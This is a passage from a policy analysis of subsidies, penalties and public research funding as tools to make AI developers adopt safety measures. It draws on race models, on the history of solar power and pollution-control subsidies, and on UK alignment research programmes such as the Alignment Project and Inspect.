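A penalty can achieve the same result in the two-firm example. If the government imposes a fine of slightly more than 6 on any developer that fails to adopt, both adopt and nobody pays the fine. Each developer then gains 2, compared with a little over 8 under the subsidy, and taxpayers save the 12. Jensen suggests that developers might even welcome a severe penalty if it assures them that their rivals will be careful too. But a government can usually fine only companies within its jurisdiction, while it could offer a subsidy more widely. Both instruments depend on an auditor who can tell whether a developer meets the threshold.

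Penalties do more damage than subsidies if the government misjudges the risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, by Han and colleagues, examines this with a model in which teams race over many rounds towards a large prize. Teams that take precautions pay for them and move more slowly, while teams that skip them risk a disaster that destroys everything they have gained.

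Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the teams are collectively better off skipping precautions. If it is above about 78%, they learn to take precautions without outside help. Intervention is needed only between those figures, where the teams would be better off if they all took precautions, but skipping them spreads because teams imitate whoever is doing well.

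The incentives in the model come from the teams themselves. A safe team can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct, or to help another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff. A punishment that stops the unsafe team completely makes safe behaviour more likely to spread throughout the middle range, while a weaker one does less. Under Han and colleagues' formula, if the punishment lowers both teams' speed by 1 in a race that would otherwise last 100 rounds, safety has the advantage only when the risk is above about 60%.

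Punishment can also slow teams down where the risk is low and everyone would gain from faster development, which the paper calls over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards kept teams safe and increased their speed without this problem. This is a reason to prefer rewards when a government is unsure how dangerous a technology is. The argument is weaker for AI catastrophes, because in the model a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, fast development would be worth less to society, and punishment would be excessive in fewer cases.

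### The prize for finishing first

A subsidy that covers the whole cost of safety still leaves developers with a reason to hurry. In the race experiment, an unsafe choice earned 1.4 units more per round than a safe one. A subsidy of 1.4 per round would have made up the difference, but the unsafe player would still have moved faster towards a prize of 100.

To estimate how much the prize matters, Gan models three competing laboratories. They race through the 18-month scenario from his single-laboratory model of computing, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

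The laboratories race because each will accept a delay only in return for a large gain in safety. Gan measures that gain as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

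Safety subsidies do not touch that last part. Gan shows what happens when every laboratory has to spend more of its computing on safety, as it might in return for a subsidy:

| Computing spent on safety | Computing that racing laboratories spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
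| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety computing cuts the risk by more than 20 percentage points. The laboratories cancel part of this large benefit by racing harder, and the risk stays far above what a common rule would achieve. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% gain in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if their pace stayed the same, but only to 66% once they speed up.

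A government could instead pay laboratories to go slower. On Gan's figures, a laboratory keeping to the common rule's pace could raise its expected payoff by about 2.7% for each month earlier it arrived. If that payoff were $100 billion, the government would have to offer each laboratory roughly $2.7 billion per month of delay, far more than it would cost to cover the computing for a filter.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories devote half their computing to capability research, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the extra hurdle comes from the contest. He also estimates how much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains, by removing the contest and the neglected danger in both possible orders and averaging the results. The contest explains 65% of the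 difference, but this falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lowered to 25%.

### Restraint without government

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, in which case a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

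Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both develop at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by only 5% a year, so racing adds five percentage points of growth. If racing also carries a constant 3% annual risk of disaster, they still earn more by racing. Now suppose public research raises the speed of safety to 80% of the maximum. Racing then adds only two points of growth, too little to offset the 3% risk, and the firms do better if both hold back.

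Each firm might still be tempted to pull ahead, but it holds back because its rival would follow and both would then be in danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back, even without government intervention, when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the result depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

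Public research looks more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's. In both models, better safety research leads to faster development. In Gan's model, the extra speed brings back some of the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can safely move faster if they stay within what safety knowledge can handle.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer that delay, the more tempting it is to race ahead. A government might therefore get more for its money if it required subsidised firms to disclose their internal capabilities as well as use a safety method.

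### How far the assumptions hold

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They did not prove the claims mathematically, and they describe the results as robust observations about the model. The results do not establish whether the model resembles the AI industry.

The model assumes complete information, meaning that the government and all developers know how productive and how cautious each developer is. A real government would have to choose whom to subsidise with much less knowledge, and companies would have an incentive to present themselves as whichever type attracts the money. This weakens the advice on choosing recipients more than the warning about small subsidies, since a government that can't tell which developer is ahead is more likely to subsidise the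 wrong one.

The model also assumes a fixed number of developers. In reality, a large subsidy to one company might drive others out, which would strengthen the finding that very large subsidies improve safety. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an informal post on the same model, Jensen suspects that the case against subsidising cautious developers depends partly on this assumption. Developers in the model always buy at least some performance, so a rival at a disadvantage takes more risks instead of dropping out. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers that know they can't win do drop out.

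Cheap computing for everyone could instead attract new competitors. Gan finds that two laboratories would devote 11% of their computing to capability research, with a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three would devote 50%, with a 75% risk, and four would devote 95%, with an 81% risk. An untargeted subsidy that attracted new competitors could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if θ were low enough for the subsidy to help the developers already in it.

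Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This is mildly encouraging, but avoiding harmful answers is much easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers. θ may also change as AI advances, so a subsidy that helps with one generation of models could do harm with the next.

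Uncertainty about θ matters less if a government pays only for certified results. If the government misjudges θ, an untargeted computing subsidy can make the race more dangerous. A certified subsidy must be larger when θ is high for developers to find it worthwhile to meet the threshold. If the offer is too small, developers turn it down and the government keeps its money.

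## What subsidies and research did for clean energy, and how far AI safety is alike

Governments have much more experience subsidising clean energy than AI safety, and solar power is their best-known success. Solar panels have become more than 10,000 times cheaper since they first went on sale in 1957. In a review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Bistline puts the cost of solar electricity at $300,000 per megawatt-hour in that year and about $20 by 2019. If public money caused that fall, a similar programme might also make AI safety methods cheaper.

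### From satellites to Chinese factories

Nemet (2019), in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries and concluded that several governments had each paid for a different stage of solar power's development. An American corporate laboratory built the first commercially usable solar cell in 1954, drawing on a century of research into how light interacts with matter. The cells were too expensive for ordinary electricity, but satellite builders would pay very high prices for power in orbit. After an oil embargo in the 1970s, the US government funded a large research programme and bought panels itself.

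Japanese electronics companies then found small markets for solar cells, such as calculators. In 1994 Japan's government began to subsidise rooftop solar panels with a rebate that declined on a schedule. About 200,000 households had taken part by the time the programme ended in 2005, according to the broadcaster PBS Wisconsin. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, reports that installation costs fell by more than 65% in the decade after the programme began.

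In 2000, Germany introduced a feed-in tariff, which guarantees solar panel owners a fixed price for each unit of electricity they generate, usually well above the market price. The tariff quadrupled the market for panels, and German companies developed machines that automated their production. PBS Wisconsin puts the tariff's cost at about $200 billion.

Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all trained in Australia, bought Western equipment and built much larger factories. Companies such as Suntech got their panels certified, which reassured sceptical German buyers. China added its own feed-in tariff in 2011 and has been the largest market since 2013. Nemet told Inside Climate News, in *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, that about 85% of production is now there. Module prices have fallen another 75% since 2017.

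### The learning curve

Economists often summarise this history with a learning curve, which relates the cost of a unit to cumulative production, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

C(x) = C₁·x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is cumulative production. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar modules the rate has been about 20% since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times its starting level, and the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it was.

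The curve makes early subsidies look attractive. If the world has made one megawatt of panels, a government can double the total by paying for one more. The tenth doubling takes 512 more megawatts, but by then each panel costs much less and private customers may be buying most of them.

This reasoning only works if production causes the fall in cost. Suppose panels become 7% cheaper every year because of advances in the computer chip industry, and production happens to double every three years. The cost then falls by about 20% per doubling (0.93³ is about 0.80), and the data fit a learning curve perfectly even though production has no effect on cost. If a government paid for extra panels, the cost would fall no faster. Lower costs can also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, notes that learning curves cannot separate progress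 that came from the industry's own decisions from progress that would have happened regardless.

### What made panels cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) examines why solar panels became cheaper. It uses an equation for the cost per watt that includes the price of silicon, the size of the factory, the share of sunlight a panel converts and several other factors. The paper applies the equation to three years. In 2015 dollars, a module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

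Dividing the credit is difficult because the factors multiply each other. If two improvements each halve a cost of 100, the first appears to save 50 and the second only 25, and the order is arbitrary. Kavlak and colleagues used a logarithmic formula that removes this problem and would credit each improvement with 37.5. They then judged what lay behind each change:

| Change | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of cost fall, 2001–2012 | Main explanation |
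|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | Half research, half economies of scale |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | Chip industry, then economies of scale |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | Economies of scale |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | Routine manufacturing experience |
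| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | Not assigned |

Over the whole period, research accounts for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22%, and routine manufacturing experience for 7%. The typical factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012, which explains why scale mattered much more in the later years.

Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that market-enlarging policies, such as feed-in tariffs, contributed about 60% of the fall. They could not separate the effects of public and private research, so they split the 59% for research equally between the two, roughly in line with spending. Adding the private half to the 22% and 7% gives 58.5%. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would still be roughly a third. But they credit policy with everything panel makers did in response to a growing market,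 including whatever they would have done in an unsubsidised one.

Gerarden tried to measure that response, using data from 2010 to 2015 for 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the market for conventional panels. He first estimated how prices and subsidies affected sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. He then inferred the companies' production costs from their market shares, and used those costs to estimate how much improvements in panel efficiency reduced them. From how often companies made such improvements, he estimated that each one cost a company about $109 million, with a confidence interval from $56 million to $202 million. He could then simulate the industry without subsidies.

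Gerarden estimates that without subsidies, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity, even if production costs had fallen just as fast. But companies that expect fewer sales also invest less in better panels. When Gerarden included this effect, the shortfall rose to 78%, and prices fell only about a third as much as they did with subsidies.

The 78% relies on an extrapolation that Gerarden calls somewhat speculative. His model covers only one kind of innovation, the gain in efficiency, which accounts for between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs. He assumes that subsidies sped up every other cost reduction in the same proportion. Counting innovation more than doubles the estimated economic benefit of the subsidies under that assumption, but raises it by only 4% otherwise. The evidence that subsidies increased panel sales is therefore much better than the evidence on how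 much cheaper subsidies made the panels.

Smaller programmes may achieve less. Bradt's study of California's solar installers found that a company's experience reduced its costs and that the knowledge spread to its competitors. Yet the state's consumer subsidy raised adoption by only 4%, and it is unclear how many recipients would have bought panels without it.

Some sceptics go further and argue that general technological progress would have made solar power cheap without subsidies. They have a point about the early decades. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing crystals. They also had customers who needed no subsidy, such as makers of satellites and calculators. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most about 23% of the fall in cost came from outside the solar industry.

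That leaves at least 77% to explain. The sceptics' case is weakest for the years after 2001, when factories grew 75-fold to supply a market that governments had created. Sales fell in Germany after mid-2012 as the tariff came down, and in Japan in 2015, even though panels were not getting more expensive. Not every critic of the subsidies expected cheap panels. The Heritage Foundation's *Subsidies and Costs in the Solar Industry* questioned whether solar power would soon be competitive. Solar might well have become cheap without support, but probably years later, and for AI safety a delay like that could matter more than the final cost.

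### Steering research from dirty to clean

Solar panels became cheap partly because researchers chose to work on them. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models that choice. In the model, an economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power, and researchers improve whichever offers the higher return. When buyers can switch easily between the two, the input with the more advanced technology offers the higher return because it has the larger market. If coal starts ahead, researchers improve it further, and it then attracts the next generation of researchers too.

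The strength of this pull depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If solar power becomes 1% cheaper relative to coal, buyers raise the ratio of solar to coal by ε%. Suppose both technologies are equally easy to improve, and ignore progress within the current period. The return on clean research, as a multiple of the return on dirty research, is then:

(Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Ac and Ad are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, and α is machinery's share of the cost of producing each input. If α is 1/3 and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. When clean technology is half as productive as dirty, research on it earns about 40% as much, so a government must multiply its return by about 2.5 to attract researchers. If the government waits until clean technology is only a quarter as productive, that multiple rises to 6.3. Once clean technology is more productive than dirty, researchers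 prefer it without a subsidy, so the government can end the subsidy.

The best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax, because the model includes both market failures that Jaffe and colleagues distinguish, pollution and knowledge spillovers. A tax alone could also move researchers away from coal, but it would have to be higher than the pollution justifies, and consumers would bear the cost. With a subsidy alone, power companies would burn too much coal until the clean technology caught up.

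Temporary support is enough only if the two inputs are close substitutes, which requires ε to be at least 1.5 when α is 1/3. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the economy will use more and more coal as it grows, even if researchers switch permanently to clean technology. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cars and tyres. Growth then requires more of both, so preventing disaster means stopping growth.

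Substitutability also affects what one group of countries can achieve alone. In the 2009 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues extended the model to a rich North and a poorer South that copies its technology. If the inputs are close enough substitutes, environmental policy in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster. Gerarden's results suggest how policy in one country can have effects abroad. He estimates that 86% of the extra solar adoption due to innovation induced by German subsidies took place outside Germany. German taxpayers who had hoped to build an export industry might resent this, but a government that funds a safety method would want other countries to adopt it.

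### The comparison with AI safety

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, compared AI safety to solar power in an early 2025 essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. Solar power looked like an expensive luxury until research, public support and mass production cut its price from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Buyers then chose it out of self-interest. The essay's example is Georgetown, a conservative Texas city that switched to renewable power in 2015 because it promised lower and more stable costs. AE Studio argues that companies that care only about profit could also come to choose safety methods.

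The essay proposes payments modelled partly on feed-in tariffs. Companies that adopt the best alignment methods, or openly test new ones, would receive computing credits, grants or preference in government contracts. Companies that do neither would not be penalised. The essay also calls for public funding of neglected research and a rule requiring computing centres on federal land to devote part of their capacity to alignment research that does not hold back capability.

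The essay first cites training on human ratings, the method behind InstructGPT, as evidence that safety can pay for itself. It then cites ten papers on methods that improve performance, but several are mainly about getting better answers to mathematics or planning problems, and count as safety research only under a generous definition. One commenter raised the practical problem that companies could collect subsidies by presenting capability work as safety work. Another objected that dangerous systems might arrive before the methods are ready. Someone who replied accepted that there might not be enough time, but thought the attempt worthwhile. The essay concedes that its methods are very unlikely to be sufficient for systems far more capable than people.

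AE Studio also published *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which makes nearly the same argument using the F-16 fighter instead of solar power, so the case for safety that pays for itself evidently does not depend on the details of solar history. The case for subsidies does depend on that history, and here AI safety differs from solar power in an important way.

Legal Planet's *The Compelling Case for Clean Energy Subsidies* (2026) bases its argument on clean power replacing dirty power. It cites a study that attributes 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to emissions from coal plants, and argues that it is worth paying for a cleaner source to avoid such harm. A weapons filter is instead an addition to the model the developer already runs. Solar power can become cheaper than coal power, but a model with a filter will always cost at least slightly more to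 run than the same model without one. Research can bring the safety tax on such a method close to zero, but a developer that cares only about cost will still leave it off.

Some safety research does resemble work on solar power. If researchers found a very different way to build AI systems that was safer from the start and roughly as useful, it would be a substitute for today's systems. It would also face the disadvantage that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because most researchers work on whichever design is already ahead. Temporary public funding could help it catch up, after which companies might adopt it without subsidies. Filters, monitoring and evaluations are more like the equipment that power companies add to a coal plant.

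### Scrubbers and carbon capture

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, from a coal plant's exhaust. Carbon capture equipment removes carbon dioxide so that the owner can store it underground. Both consume some of the plant's energy and produce no electricity, so an owner normally has no commercial reason to install either.

American regulators limited sulphur emissions mainly by compulsion. A 1971 standard limited emissions from new coal plants, but owners could often meet it by burning low-sulphur coal. A stricter standard in 1979 practically required scrubbers at new plants. In 1990 Congress capped total emissions from power plants and let owners trade permits.

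Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience Curves for Power Plant Emission Control Technologies*, estimated that the capital cost of scrubbers fell by about 11% with each doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the cost to 31% of its original level, compared with 11% for solar. The caution about correlation applies here too, but regulation clearly created the market for scrubbers.

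The type of rule affected what engineers improved. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared patents with data from individual plants. Before 1990, when new plants had to have a scrubber, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. After 1990, every extra tonne removed saved the owner a permit, and new inventions removed more sulphur. A law that only requires AI developers to have a filter, or a flat payment for having one, might likewise lead to cheaper filters that stop no more attacks.

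For carbon capture, the United States has relied mostly on subsidies. The 45Q tax credit began in 2008 at $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide stored, or $10 if an oil company used the gas to push more oil out of the ground. In 2018 Congress raised the top rate to $50, phased in over several years, and in 2022 it raised the rate to $85. In *Carbon Capture and Storage in the United States* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office counted 15 operating facilities, able to capture about 0.4% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Most were at sites such as natural gas processing and ethanol plants, where capture is relatively cheap.

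A credit of $20 a tonne does nothing for a plant that must spend $60 to capture each tonne, just as a subsidy of 5 did nothing in the two-developer example. The higher rates seem to have attracted more interest, since the Congressional Budget Office found another 121 facilities under construction or in development. Many of those may never operate. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the Department of Energy had spent nearly $684 million on eight coal projects, only one of which led to a working facility.

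That facility, Petra Nova in Texas, began capturing carbon dioxide in 2017 and sold it to an oil field. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the owners switched off the capture equipment, which the coal unit could run without. The equipment did not restart until 2023.

Mandates did more for scrubbers than the credit has so far done for carbon capture, partly because the policies differ, but also because carbon capture costs more, uses far more of a plant's energy and needs pipelines and storage sites. The two cases suggest that a subsidy for an add-on must cover its full cost for as long as the government wants the add-on to run. An AI filter that adds 1% to computing costs is closer to a scrubber in cost, so a mandate for it would be easier to bear than one for carbon capture.

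### Mass production, time and measurement

Solar panels also suited subsidies because they are a standard product that works at almost any size. According to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, the largest installations are a billion times larger than the smallest, so manufacturers could start with customers who needed very little power and would pay a high price for it. Each new market was larger than the last, but its customers were less willing to pay.

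Research lowered the cost of solar power more than larger-scale production did. AI safety has a close counterpart to the gains from research but not to those from scale, because copying software already costs almost nothing. The solar record therefore supports funding safety research more than it supports paying developers to deploy more of the same method. Developers can still learn from deployment, since a filter on real traffic receives attacks and harmless questions that its designers did not foresee.

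Software can also improve much faster than hardware. The computing overhead of Anthropic's weapons filter fell more than twentyfold between papers published in 2025 and 2026, while the cost of solar modules took from 1980 to 2012 to fall by a similar proportion. However, this is a single filter, its first version left a lot of room for improvement, and the figures come from its developer. The gain may also be less durable than an improvement in solar panels, because attackers adapt to filters and each new model may need new safeguards.

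AI safety may have much less time than clean energy had, so speed matters. Nemet notes that solar power took six decades to become cheap, which he considers too slow even for climate change. An article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, notes that the greatest climate risks lie decades or even centuries ahead, while some AI experts warn of catastrophe within the next several years. Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months at full speed. In about its first 18 months, Germany's tariff did little more than enlarge the market. If a government starts a subsidy now and relies on a decade of deployment to make safety methods cheap, the benefit may come too late.

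Results are also harder to measure in AI safety. A feed-in tariff pays for metered electricity, so a panel that does not work earns nothing. Gerarden could study innovation in solar panels because every manufacturer reports efficiency in the same verifiable unit. Nobody can count the weapons that an AI system's filter prevented people from building. Inspectors can count the known attacks the filter stops, but a developer might prepare for those and remain vulnerable to others.

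Even when a subsidy is tied to a measurable quantity, companies may not claim it honestly. The 45Q tax credit pays for each tonne of captured carbon dioxide, and in 2020 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that companies without an approved monitoring plan had claimed nearly $900 million of the roughly $1 billion in credits.

### When support ends suddenly

Solar manufacturers invested in large factories because they expected governments to keep supporting demand. Even an announcement could change those expectations. The Heritage Foundation noted that shares in panel makers fell around the world when Germany lowered its subsidy rate.

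The United States went further in July 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act scheduled an early end to its main tax credits for wind and solar projects. To qualify, developers had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. Nemet told Inside Climate News that a credit worth 25 to 30% would fall to zero within about 18 months, and that nobody had expected this until a few months earlier. He contrasted this with a gradual phase-out, which Japan had planned for its rooftop rebate from the start.

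Investors reacted before the law passed. The research company BloombergNEF reported that commitments to US renewable energy projects were 36%, or $20.5 billion, lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. Part of the drop came from developers hurrying to start projects in late 2024, while they could be sure of the credits. Until the Treasury published its rules in August 2025, companies trying to plan projects had to guess which ones would still qualify. Business groups called the rules harsh, but analysts found them more lenient than expected, and shares in leading solar companies jumped.

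Nemet still expects American solar power to grow, because by 2025 it was cheap enough to compete without the credits. Past subsidies also have a lasting effect, because the owners of existing rooftop panels have already paid nearly all of the cost and have no reason to switch the panels off when support ends.

A developer pays to run a safety filter on every query, as Petra Nova's owners paid to capture every tonne of carbon dioxide. If a new government cancels the subsidy, the developer can switch the filter off the same day. Cheaper methods from publicly funded research would remain available, though a developer would still need a reason other than the subsidy to use them.

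## Public funding of AI safety research

A research grant can produce a safety method that remains usable after the government that funded it leaves office, but the grant covers only the early stages. Someone still has to turn the method into working software, and a developer has to decide to run it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs one of the larger public schemes. Its Alignment Project funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that over £27 million was available. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

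### Topics and winners

One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University for work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether developers could use that predictability to steer training towards safer models.

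This is unlikely to succeed, and a company with a product to ship has little reason to fund it. The institute deliberately spread its money across many such projects. Another grant supports economists who study rules and incentives for AI systems. A third went to LawZero, a non-profit that is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Funding many approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work, but a broad call also gives researchers a reason to present their existing work as safety research. The optimiser project shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from other AI research. Its team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which could help developers build more powerful models as well as safer ones.

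The AI Security Institute opened the call for the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September, receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for the first assessment. The 101 shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with help from institute staff, before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the winners. About 7% of all applicants succeeded, compared with nearly 60% of those shortlisted. Most rejections therefore came at the first assessment, the quickest stage, where reviewers are most likely to miss a good idea from an unfamiliar field.

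Conflicts of interest are another risk, because the field is small. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. A funder that wants the best experts can hardly avoid such overlaps, so it needs clear rules about who takes part in which decision.

Under the guidance, decisions were due by 19 November, and the public announcement came in February, nearly seven months after the call opened. That is more than a third of the 18 months in Gan's scenario. Other British funders have similar trouble. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* describes very high application volumes and low success rates at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funder that also backs the Alignment Project. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Its plans include letting staff reject some applications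 early and making more use of distributed review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. AI tools that make applications easier to write may increase their number and make this target harder to meet.

Both February announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By mid-August that round had produced no winners, and the institute said on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, without saying how much would go to outside researchers.

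### Computing and access to models

Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test their optimiser at a meaningful scale, which takes a lot of computing power. The Alignment Project can provide cloud computing, as well as credits for sending requests to companies' models. The credits help researchers study how a finished model behaves, but they usually don't give access to the model's internal numbers, and they can't be used to test an optimiser, which has to run during training.

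Academics can train smaller models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones, but often only a leading developer can check whether they do. OpenAI has acknowledged this advantage. In a statement reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it called frontier developers uniquely positioned to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models.

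Companies can contribute access to their models as well as cash. The Treasury's October package included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the Alignment Project's budget. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, unless chips are so scarce that each free request displaces a paying customer. Credits also leave researchers dependent on the companies whose products they study.

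The timing of payments can also exclude applicants. For its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme that offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, the institute planned to pay monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that never happens. A large university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle to do so. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* allows payment in advance in exceptional cases.

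### From a paper to a product

If the optimiser works and the team publishes it, the team would have little reason to spend another year writing reliable code for other people, because universities reward new findings. A developer's engineers would have to adapt the method to a training system spread across thousands of chips, and the developer would then have to risk an expensive training run on it.

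The University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, says in its *AI-deas Sprint Programme Call 2026* (2026) that too many strong AI ideas stall between a promising result and a working prototype. The programme, which covers AI research generally, offers researchers six months of technical support and introductions to organisations that might use the result. Safety methods face a further obstacle because knowledge spillovers give each developer a reason to let a competitor pay for the engineering.

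Even after a method is finished, its cost affects whether developers adopt it. If the new optimiser trained models as quickly as existing ones, developers might adopt it out of curiosity or caution. If it needed 10% more computing, it would add a safety tax to one of a developer's largest expenses, and the grant would have done nothing to offset it.

Because a project can fail at any stage, a funder should expect few of the projects it funds to reach users. If half of the remaining projects got through each of four later stages (a clear result, a test on a large model, engineering and deployment), about four of the 60 would be used. The funders would have spent about £7 million for each one. That would be cheap for a method that became standard across the industry, but expensive for one that a single company used for a year.

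### Developers in other countries

A British law binds companies that do business in Britain, and a British subsidy reaches only companies that apply for it. A developer in Hangzhou can ignore both, but its engineers can read a published paper the day it appears and use the method without anyone's permission.

Foreign developers are catching up with the leading closed models. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. They performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that persuades its own companies to guard a dangerous ability may have only about half a year before a company it cannot influence makes a similar ability freely available.

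For downloadable models, a government gets more from funding research on safety training than research on filters. A filter is separate software, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Training changes the model itself, so every copy starts with the safeguards, although a determined user can remove some of them with further training.

Publication saves foreign companies the cost of doing the research themselves, but it cannot make them want to use the method. Attackers can also read published papers, so if a project finds a new way around existing safeguards, the funder may do better to share the details privately with developers and publish after they have had time to respond.

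### Inspect

In 2024 the institute also released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. An evaluator supplies questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (including any tools it may use), and a rule for scoring the results. The evaluator can then run the same test on models from different companies and compare them fairly.

Inspect is close to what economists call a public good. One person's use doesn't limit anyone else's, and because the code is open, nobody can be made to pay for it. Several companies have built similar software for themselves, but a company would gain little from making its tests comparable with everyone else's.

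Several independent organisations that test models now use Inspect, including Apollo Research, Epoch AI and METR. METR moved its evaluations to Inspect from Vivaria, software it had written itself, which is better evidence of Inspect's value than download counts. Canada's Vector Institute has helped build a shared library of tests that run on Inspect.

Inspect avoided most of the obstacles that face the optimiser. The institute's engineers built it for their own daily work, so it was a usable product from the start, and a testing organisation can adopt it with some staff time and without losing customers. However, its contribution to safety is indirect, because the developer must still decide to act when a test shows that a model helps with cyberattacks.

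### Programmes in other countries

A second British public funder in this field, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs high-risk research and launched its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. If this worked for advanced AI, it would give developers much stronger assurance than any test can, but it is a more distant goal than a better filter. In autumn 2026, ARIA was still offering funding under both Safeguarded AI and a newer programme, Scaling Trust.

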